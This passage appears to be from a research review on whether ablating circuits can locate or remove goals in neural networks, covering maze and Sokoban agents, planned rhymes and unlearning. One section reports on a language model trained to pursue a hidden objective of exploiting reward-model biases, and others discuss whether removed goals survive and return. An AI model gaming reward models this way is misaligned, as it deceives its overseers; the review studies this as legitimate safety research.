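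Searching without a primary set quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads form about 178 million sets of three, and there would be far more sets of single neurons. Grouping components by role first, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest, would reduce the search but could miss a backup whose role nobody has recognised.

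A second backup can also hide the first. In the OR gate with three inputs, suppose the researcher knows only about A. With A removed, removing either B or D alone has no effect because the other compensates, so both score zero and the search finds neither. Real compensation is usually partial, so each backup would probably show some effect, but it could be small.

The researcher can add the heads already found to the primary set and search again. This takes about half as many runs as the first round, because the effects in the intact model don't change. The researcher has reason to continue in GPT-2 small, where about half the margin remains after the name-movers and all eight published backups are removed. But each round removes more of the network, so the control sets have to grow too. Gong and colleagues give no rule for when to stop.

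## What have interventions on goal-like circuits shown?

Most measurements of compensation come from tasks in which a model completes a name, a fact or a repeated sequence. Researchers have also altered parts of game-playing agents and language models that seem to hold a target or a plan. These experiments show that changing such a part can redirect behaviour, but few of them tested whether the rest of the network compensates for losing it.

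### The maze agent's cheese channels

The maze agent has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Mini and colleagues ran it on about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside the corner region where it lay during training. In each maze, the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes. Three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that features of the maze affect which goal the network pursues.

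Mini and colleagues picked the eleven cheese channels by eye from 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activations of all eleven channels with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice mainly through the location of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

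As a control, Mini and colleagues replaced eleven randomly chosen channels from outside the set. They measured how much the agent's move probabilities changed, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location could differ, but 70% of that effect remained when the location was the same. Mini and colleagues say this is weaker support than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's location. They suggest they may have picked channels that affect the agent's moves more in general.

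Mini and colleagues also removed the cheese from the maze and set a single activation in one channel to a high value. The agent often went to the matching place in the maze. They scored each edit by the probability of each move along the path to the chosen square, averaged so that long and short paths are comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so they infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they didn't find.

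That inference is plausible, but a hand-tuned spot of activation only crudely copies what real cheese produces. A fairer test would record all eleven channels in a run with cheese on the chosen square and insert those activations into a run without cheese. If the agent still sought the square less than it seeks real cheese, other channels would have to carry part of the signal.

Mini and colleagues call the goal representation redundant and distributed because several channels track the cheese. Tracking alone isn't yet evidence of parallel redundancy. Editing a single channel can often steer the agent, but only removing the channels separately and together would show whether the agent could do without that channel.

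Mini and colleagues came closer to removing the goal by subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. In 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese at the fork. In many mazes the agent behaved as if the cheese weren't there, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first. The subtraction therefore seems to stop the agent from seeing cheese at a particular place rather than remove its tendency to seek cheese.

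Adding a similar vector for the top right-hand corner drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go there. Compensation could explain this, or the vector may capture only part of what draws the agent to the corner.

### Plans in Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Two studies examined agents with the same design, a recurrent network that runs its three layers three times before every move and keeps a memory between moves.

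*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for the agent's plan with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if the agent was still working on its plan.

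To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent took the long route to solve the level. They compared the results with those from random vectors of similar size.

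| Layer altered | Agent's route, plan vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, plan vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan vectors did much better than random vectors on average, but the random baseline is uncertain. It comes from five sets of vectors per condition, and for the agent's route the standard deviation between sets was over 30 percentage points, so some random vectors must have redirected the agent quite often.

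The interventions changed the agent's plan but not its aim, since an intervention counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level. Bush and colleagues also repeated the "never" part at every step. Without this repetition, the agent might have restored the short route, because it sees the board again before each move. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the agent would recover from a single disturbance.

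Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, removed stored plans instead of adding new ones. They examined all 96 channels of the network's hidden state and classed 59 as path channels, which are active where the agent or a box will later move in a certain direction. They then zeroed what selected channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from a single observation. This removes long-term information but still lets the channels do short-term work.

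| Channels whose memory they erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second row is a matched control, with as many channels erased as in the third. The difference between the two rows isn't due to the number of channels erased, so plan memory matters more than other memory.

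The first two rows also give a rough measure of redundancy. Erasing the 37 random path channels, 63% of the total, caused 72% of the full loss. If the remaining 22 could easily take over, the loss should have been much smaller.

The share of levels solved is hard to interpret, though, because mistakes in Sokoban can be permanent. If an ablation gave each move a 2% chance of making the level unsolvable, the agent would have only a 36% chance of still being able to solve it after 50 moves. A small change in how the agent chooses each move can therefore cause a large fall in the share of levels solved.

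The experiment also tests the agent's memory of its plan more than its representation of its goal. Eight of the 37 other channels mainly mark the locations of targets and other objects. Erasing what these eight channels store may do little harm because the agent can still see the targets on the board.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found how the network chooses between routes. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both appear in the path channels, and the slightly stronger one soon suppresses the other. When they zeroed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. Removing the stronger route might also release the weaker one, and the agent would still reach its target. Something similar already happens at obstacles, where negative activations spread back along a blocked path and let an alternative emerge.

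The agent's preference for short routes doesn't seem to be stored in any channel. The agent learned this preference because training penalised every move, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't represent a route's length. Paths grow a few squares at a time from the boxes and the targets, so a short route usually joins up first and then suppresses competing routes.

### Planned rhymes in a language model

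Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes selects a rhyming word before it starts the line that ends with that word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this with a second network, trained to imitate the model's MLP layers using "features", units that often stand for a recognisable concept. They used this network to form hypotheses about which features matter, then tested them by altering the features in the original model.

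In Lindsey and colleagues' main example, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it", and the model's second line ends with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different second line that led naturally to "habit".

Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the model's immediate target, but the model still produced a rhyme. This supports the claim that the features carried the goal of ending on "rabbit", but counts against the claim that they carried the goal of rhyming, unless there is evidence that something compensated for their loss. No dormant part had to switch on to produce the rhyme, since "habit" was already a candidate and suppressing "rabbit" removed the main alternative.

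However, a strong enough signal for a particular word can evidently override the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues also inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word. Some of these lines no longer rhymed. For example, after a first line ending in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

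Features for the rhyming sound itself are better candidates for representing the aim of rhyming, because they activate both "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues altered these too and found that they strongly influenced the last word. But the prompt specifies a rhyming couplet, so the model could infer the aim from it again while writing the second line.

As a control for location, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features while promoting "green", and repeated this at different tokens. The intervention affected the last word only when they applied it at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed the features.

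Other language models rely on planned rhymes less consistently. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, but patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B depended on those activations. The other models might not use the information, or they might recompute the rhyme later from the first line. Recomputing it would be a form of parallel redundancy, which patching those activations alone wouldn't reveal.

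*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found features in Qwen-3 models that represent a planned word, such as "accountant", and led the model to write "an" instead of "a" before it. A closely related paper, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, reports that ablating such features changes the output. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

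*What's the plan?* (2026) counts planning as successful only with evidence that a representation both helps cause the target word and makes the preceding words more likely to lead to it. The second requirement matters for a claim about goals because a feature could force the last word of a line without influencing the words leading up to it.

### A model with a hidden objective

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a language model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden objective. The objective was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. The training texts described these biases as the findings of a fictional study. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on only some of the biases, but it came to act on the rest as well, which suggests that it had learned a general strategy and not just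 a list of habits.

One feature represented the idea of these biases. It was active in all 100 short user-assistant conversations, whatever their topic, but in only one of 100 when the researchers removed the conversation format. Several other features behaved similarly. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features together and measured three behaviours.

| Behaviour | Had training rewarded it? | Before | After suppression |
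|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem itself | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| Telling the user to call the emergency services | No | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |

This experiment is the closest of those described here to an ablation test of a language model's objective. The features are linked to three behaviours, including two that training never rewarded, and suppressing the features reduced all three. The last two figures come from 50 sampled answers to one prompt about law schools, so they don't show how general the effect is.

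The 12% and 6% that remained after suppression might come from features the researchers hadn't identified, from other components compensating for the loss, or from routes that never depended on the objective. The published account doesn't identify which, and it includes no comparison with suppressing unrelated features in these examples.

A fourth behaviour shows that the last possibility is realistic. Training had rewarded the model for adding chocolate to recipes, even where it didn't belong. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features promoted this answer only weakly. Features for ordinary cooking topics promoted it more strongly, without depending on the bias features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training had "hardwired" chocolate into recipes in addition to strengthening the general objective.

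If the model kept recommending chocolate after a researcher ablated the objective, the result could reflect a habit left over from training rather than a second copy of the objective. In this case, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". But the researchers used negative steering, which drives a feature's signal past zero and can push the model away from the old answer. The result therefore doesn't show that removing the signal alone would have changed the answer.

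### Recovery during generation

Compensation within a single forward pass ends when the model produces its next token. The model can still recover over later tokens, because it reads what it has already written. It can detect an error in its answer and start again, even if the later layers didn't compensate when it wrote the first wrong word. Similarly, an agent can correct a wrong move with a later one.

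McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied such recovery in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by distracting models while they answered questions. The researchers added a vector for an irrelevant concept to the residual stream at every token, strongly enough that first attempts averaged about 30 points out of 100. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. The model began writing about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant answer. The score rose from 0 to 75, although the second attempt still included an irrelevant law from optics.

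Llama-3.3-70B restarted in only 7.4% of about 4,900 answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without the added vector contained a restart, so the vector was responsible for the restarts. The scoring counted only explicit restarts, so it missed answers that returned to the question without comment.

To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to the same model without the distracting vector. Without the vector, the model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% with it. About 95% of these restarts led to an improvement, compared with about 50% with the vector. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect that its activations have been altered.

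The text explains less of what happens afterwards. In 447 cases of recovery, the researchers compared how relevant the model's writing was under continued steering.

| What the steered model had to work with | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| No earlier text | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage as long as the recovered text | 30.4 |
| The natural text after its own correction | 54.5 |

An on-topic passage accounted for roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from the correction's wording, which may give the model a clearer reason to stay on topic, or from internal processes that resist the distraction. McKenzie and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations.

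They also ablated 26 features that distinguished answers paired with the right question from answers paired with the wrong one. The rate of successful recovery fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. When they instead ablated random features matched for how often and how strongly they were active, the rate was 4.2%, close to the original. On 20 new prompts, ablating the 26 features reduced recovery by 30–45%. These features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries don't depend on them.

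McKenzie and colleagues distinguish this from the Hydra effect, which takes place inside the model's later layers rather than in the text it writes. The two also differ in which controls can block them. Freezing requires an intact run on the same text, so it can't be used once the altered model writes a different word. A researcher can instead give the altered and intact models the same text at every step, which prevents the altered model from recovering through its own words. McKenzie and colleagues also gave an intact model the altered model's text, which shows how much effect the words have on their own.

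This matters for goals because they show up over long stretches of behaviour. Suppose an ablation leaves an agent in a long corridor with a 60% chance of stepping towards its target and a 40% chance of stepping away. It would need 50 steps on average to cover ten squares. Someone who recorded only whether it arrived would conclude that the ablation had done nothing, although the agent's preference at each step had become much weaker. Sokoban has the opposite problem, because a single bad push can hide an otherwise intact ability to pursue the target.

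A model can also recover an aim from its context. In the distraction experiments, the user's question stayed in the prompt, so the model could reread its task at any point and could have recovered without a second internal copy of the aim. The experiments also don't show how a model would respond if researchers steered it against a goal it had acquired in training, since every distracting concept was irrelevant to the task. McKenzie and colleagues leave steering on safety-relevant concepts, such as honesty, to future work.

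### Which studies controlled for compensation?

| Study | What they altered | Comparison | Parts altered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues | Channels that track the cheese | Random channels, and mazes with the cheese in the same place | Eleven channels |
| Bush and colleagues | Planned routes | Random vectors of similar size | Several squares on two routes |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Stored plans | An equal number of other channels | Up to 59 channels |
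| Lindsey and colleagues, rhymes | Planned words | The same change at other tokens | Features for two rhyming words |
| Lindsey and colleagues, hidden objective | Features for reward-model biases | None described | Several features |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Features linked to self-correction | Matched random features | 26 features |

Most of these studies used some kind of matched control, which makes it less likely that general damage explains the results. But all of them altered several parts together, and a test for hidden redundancy also needs to remove parts separately. Mini and colleagues came closest when they edited one channel and then all eleven, but they were inserting a target, not removing one.

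None of the main experiments compares runs where later components can respond to the intervention with runs where those components are frozen. Lindsey and colleagues froze some activations, but only up to the layer where their intervention ended, so later layers could still compensate. In the maze agent, freezing everything after the cheese channels would prevent compensation but also hide the channels' own effect, and nobody has yet identified which later parts pass on the cheese's location and which might compensate.

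## What may be claimed about where a goal is located?

A researcher who says that an agent's goal is in circuit C could be making any of four claims.

| Claim | What it says | What would support it | How compensation bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | C carries the goal in the intact model | C's activity tracks the target, and the agent's choice depends on C with possible backups frozen | Can hide C's role in an ordinary ablation |
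| Necessity | The goal-directed behaviour stops without C | Removing C ends the behaviour and spares other abilities | Refutes the claim if the behaviour survives |
| Control | Changing C is enough to redirect the behaviour | Giving C the signal for another target sends the agent there | Can weaken a redirection, but doesn't count against one that works |
| Exclusivity | Nothing else carries the goal | Searches and joint removals find no other carrier | Refutes the claim if the compensating part carries the target too |

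The usual localization claim is that the network uses C, and nothing else, to carry the goal. An ordinary ablation tests whether C is necessary, and C may be unnecessary even if it carries the goal in every intact run.

In a hypothetical maze agent, component C marks the square with the cheese, and a later component picks moves that lead to the marked square. Component B can also locate the cheese, but it marks the square only when C doesn't.

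| Change to the network | Where the agent goes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| None | To the cheese | |
| C marks another square | To that square | Control holds |
| C removed | To the cheese | Necessity fails |
| C removed, B frozen | Nowhere in particular | Use holds |
| C removed, B marks another square | To that square | Exclusivity fails |

Because there is a backup, the claims of necessity and exclusivity are false, but the claims of use and control may still be true. A different backup could also undermine the claim of control. If B always marked the cheese and the agent followed the stronger mark, changing C's mark might not change the route.

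The claim that only C carries the goal can also be read in two ways. It is true of the intact agent, because B is inactive there, but false if it means that no other part can carry the goal. Anyone who wants to remove the goal by removing C needs the second, stronger claim to be true.

A part that merely stops opposing C's signal can raise a score, but it can't supply the cheese's location. So if C's signal is really gone and the agent still finds the cheese wherever the researcher puts it, some other part must be supplying that location.

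When intact, GPT-2 small also uses its name-mover heads, but they usually aren't necessary for it to rank the right name above the wrong one.

A behaviour can also depend on a component that doesn't encode the specific information the behaviour uses. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zeroed twelve selected neurons in a small Qwen model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. The margin for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also barely changed the margin. Their activity was nearly the same on every question, so it couldn't have carried the information that the answer was Paris. Similarly, an agent might stop seeking cheese after losing a circuit that never encoded the cheese's position. That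 circuit might supply a constant attraction to cheese, which is arguably part of the goal, or just a background signal that many abilities need.

### Redirecting a behaviour and locating it

Most of the experiments on game-playing agents and planned rhymes tested control. Work on stored facts suggests that control is weak evidence for use.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared where a fact seems to be stored with where researchers can change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a denoising method. They added random noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in", restored the original outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. They then edited the fact with ROME, a method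 that alters the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, the edit should work best at layers with a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where researchers normally apply ROME to this model, and close to zero at most other layers. ROME achieved more than 96% of the largest possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, even for facts that tracing placed elsewhere.

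The scores were so uniform that tracing had little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, and other aims such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. After accounting for which layer was edited, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in editing success. That maximum came from an artificial task that used the same noisy prompts as the tracing.

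Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers have accumulated. In their view, tracing still shows where information is carried, and editing shows where to intervene, which is a separate question. They tested only short factual prompts and two fairly old models, so the result may not extend to goals.

Wang and Veitch (2025) give a more direct warning in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They repeated an experiment that had made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by adding vectors to 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. These were the heads whose activity, as measured by probes, best separated true answers from false ones. The same kind of vector was much less effective at 16 random heads, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is localized.

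Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Edits at the chosen heads worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful, but edits at random heads often did too. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time and found five where an edit matched that performance. None of the five had stood out in the probes. The chosen heads may have done better earlier because the same activations determined both the choice of heads and the vectors.

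A trained edit can write a new instruction into a component that never held one. Replacing a circuit's activity with its own activity from another maze gives the researcher less freedom to introduce something new. If this swap redirects the model and the same swap in matched components fails, the result is better evidence that the model uses the goal information in that circuit. It still doesn't support the claim that the goal is located only there.

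### Several circuits for one behaviour

Some researchers look for a circuit by asking which part of the network can produce the behaviour alone. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this method identifies a single circuit. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In it, they found 85 different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of which logical steps its neurons performed.

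As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts don't mean that each network has dozens of independent mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit as a standalone network, which shows that it could produce the behaviour, but not that the intact network relies on it. Many of the circuits may also share most of their neurons. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may differ from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

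Yavuz looked for something similar in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions needed two steps, such as finding the main character of *The Lion King* (Simba) and then that character's enemy (Scar). For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and set them to their values from the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases. Doing the same to random neurons never had this effect.

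Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, but in 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence is tentative. The experiment also tests control, so it shows that separate subsets can redirect the answer, but not whether each carries it in the intact model.

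Two replies accept that circuits needn't be unique but draw different lessons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classes the Hydra effect as overdetermination and argues that preferring the simplest circuit won't always pick out one, because two equally simple circuits can fit. It recommends more targeted interventions and, if several explanations still fit, reporting all of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. If circuits for the same behaviour differ in function, further tests may be able to tell them apart.

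Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic response, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and manipulate the model. That standard works for steering but not for deletion. A researcher who can redirect an agent through C needn't care whether D would also have worked, but an agent that loses C may go on using D.

### Three views of what a goal is

Suppose researchers remove C, confirm that its signal is gone, and find that the agent still reaches the cheese in new mazes. The conclusion they should draw about the goal depends partly on how they define a goal.

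On one view, a goal is a target that the agent represents internally. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that wanting something is a relation to an internal representation of it, and that such representations cause behaviour. On this view, the failed ablation means that the agent has another representation of the target, which either took over from C or was already guiding the agent. The researchers should then look for a part whose alteration sends the agent to a different square, and this search can fail.

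Another view is that the goal is spread over many parts, so that no single removal ends it. The psychologist Karl Lashley reached a similar conclusion about rats in the 1920s. He destroyed different areas of their cortex and found that their errors in mazes depended much more on how much he destroyed than on where. Walter Hunter objected that rats find their way using several senses, each of which could depend on a particular area, so a larger lesion might remove more of them.

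The same two explanations are possible for a network. If the goal is spread out, the ablation should fail, and the loss should grow as more parts are removed. But unless someone who holds this view predicts how much removal it takes, the view could fit any result. The network might also hold a spread-out goal in either of two ways, as several complete copies of the target or as many fragments that are not enough on their own. A small surviving part could sustain the behaviour only if the network contained complete copies.

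The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a third view, on which a system has a goal if treating it as a rational agent with that goal reliably predicts what it does. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he described a chess program whose behavior led the designer of a rival program to say that it wants to get its queen out early. This description helps an opponent predict the program's moves, although the program contains no explicit rule to that effect. On this view, the agent without C still has its goal, because it still goes where the cheese is. The ablation has shown something about the machinery behind the goal, but the goal itself may have no more of a location than a car's top speed does.

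Critics reply that behaviour isn't enough. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. He argued that it would seem intelligent but wouldn't be, because of how it produces its answers. An agent with a stored move for every maze would likewise seem to seek cheese. Dennett's defenders can answer that no real machine could store all of those replies. A machine could store the moves for a few small mazes, though, which is one reason to test agents on new layouts. Fodor's followers also ask why treating a system as an agent predicts its behaviour so well if nothing inside it corresponds to its goals.

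The same view need not apply to every goal. The Sokoban agent has channels that mark its targets, but apparently none that stores its preference for short routes. An ablation meant to remove that preference could fail because no single circuit holds it, whereas ablating the channels for a particular target could fail because a backup takes over.

### Is compensation a sign that a model protects its goal?

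Some philosophers have treated resistance to disturbance as a mark of goals. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), R. B. Braithwaite identified "plasticity", the ability to reach the same end in different circumstances by different means. Ernest Nagel added persistence, in which changes in a system offset disturbances that would otherwise take it off course. A body that starts to shiver when the air turns cold is persistent in this sense.

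GPT-2 small compensates for ablated components even when it is only predicting a name, and McGrath and colleagues found compensation when a larger model completed facts about athletes. Although this can look like protecting a goal, it would be odd to conclude that GPT-2 small is protecting a goal of writing "Mary". Part of the repair is only the arithmetic of normalisation.

Nagel faced a related difficulty with a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a push, though few people would say it has a goal. He tried to exclude such cases by requiring the disturbance and the response to be independent of each other. The ball fails this requirement because the force that returns it depends directly on how far it has been pushed. In copy suppression, the opposition likewise weakens because the signal that drives it has weakened.

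Braithwaite and Nagel were also concerned with the outcome a system reaches, mostly when its circumstances change. An agent can meet their standard without any internal backup. If it still reaches the cheese after someone moves the cheese or blocks the usual path, it shows plasticity, even if cutting one circuit would permanently end the behaviour. A model can also compensate for ablated attention heads without doing anything that anyone would call pursuing a goal.

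To find out whether a network compensates more for damage to goal circuits than to other circuits, researchers could compare the two within one agent. They would ablate the circuit for the target and, separately, a circuit that contributes about as much, such as one that detects walls, then measure what share of each lost contribution later components restore. Similar shares would suggest that compensation is a general property of the network. A larger share for the target could still have an ordinary cause, since training may build more redundancy into whatever signals most affect reward. Recovery within a single forward pass doesn't show that the system is protecting a goal in the sense that worries people, which would mean acting differently because a change threatens that goal.

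### Deleting a circuit to remove a goal

Deleting a circuit amounts to a permanent ablation, so any compensation seen in the experiment will recur every time the edited model runs. Later training adds another risk because it changes the weights.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, measured how fast a model can regain a lost ability. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to label names of people, places and organisations, then disabled the half of its neurons most associated with place names. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of labels that are correct, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, the score recovered to 0.915. The concept of place names tended to reappear in earlier layers, and in neurons that had responded to similar concepts before.

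This was relearning rather than self-repair, and it doesn't show that the concept had survived, because the retraining taught the original task again. Removing half the neurons is also a crude intervention. In a related model, DistilGPT2, Lo and colleagues found that removing the same number of neurons at random did more harm than removing the place-name neurons.

Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular information, provides a better test of what survives. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used several standard methods to make a Llama model forget a set of facts, reducing its accuracy on them to zero. Retraining it on 10% or 30% of those facts substantially restored its accuracy on the rest. The retraining data didn't contain the rest, so some trace of them must have remained in the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that forgotten content can return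 even after training on separate, harmless data. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that one common family of methods tends to suppress knowledge without erasing it.

The same test would work for a goal. After deleting the circuit, researchers could retrain the agent on a few mazes, or on an unrelated task, and compare it with an agent that had never learned to seek cheese. If the edited agent starts seeking cheese much sooner, the deletion probably left part of the goal behind. The comparison agent should also be able to navigate and recognise cheese, because those skills would speed up relearning too.

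Better localization may make deletion more durable. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing which weights to change when replacing facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Choosing components by their effect on the output often did no better than changing the whole model. Results were more durable when the edits targeted the MLP layers that look up a fact and add it to the residual stream, before later components extract the answer. Retraining models edited this way on half of the replaced facts brought back the other half slowly or not at all.

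Guo and colleagues suggest that choosing components by their effect on the output tends to find the parts that extract and format an answer. Changing those parts can leave the information in place, where the model can still reach it by another route. If the same is true of a goal, ablating components chosen this way would remove the ones that turn a target into moves but leave the target in place.

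Checking any such choice is difficult because nobody knows where a trained model stores things. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by deciding the location in advance. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, and restricted training on each group of people to that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Current unlearning methods mostly missed the right weights, even when the models stopped giving the details, and the details could still be recovered. When they restricted a simple method to the correct weights, it erased the details well, and the erasure resisted attempts to recover them.

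This is consistent with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether an edit changes the model's answer. Edits in many locations can do that. LACUNA also tests whether the old information is still there after the edit, which depends heavily on where the edit is made. However, Boglioni and colleagues forced the information into a small set of weights, while ordinary training can spread a goal across the whole network.

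Researchers could train an agent in the same way, so that only a chosen set of weights learns to seek cheese. They would then know where the goal is located before running an ablation test, and could count how often compensation makes the test give the wrong location.
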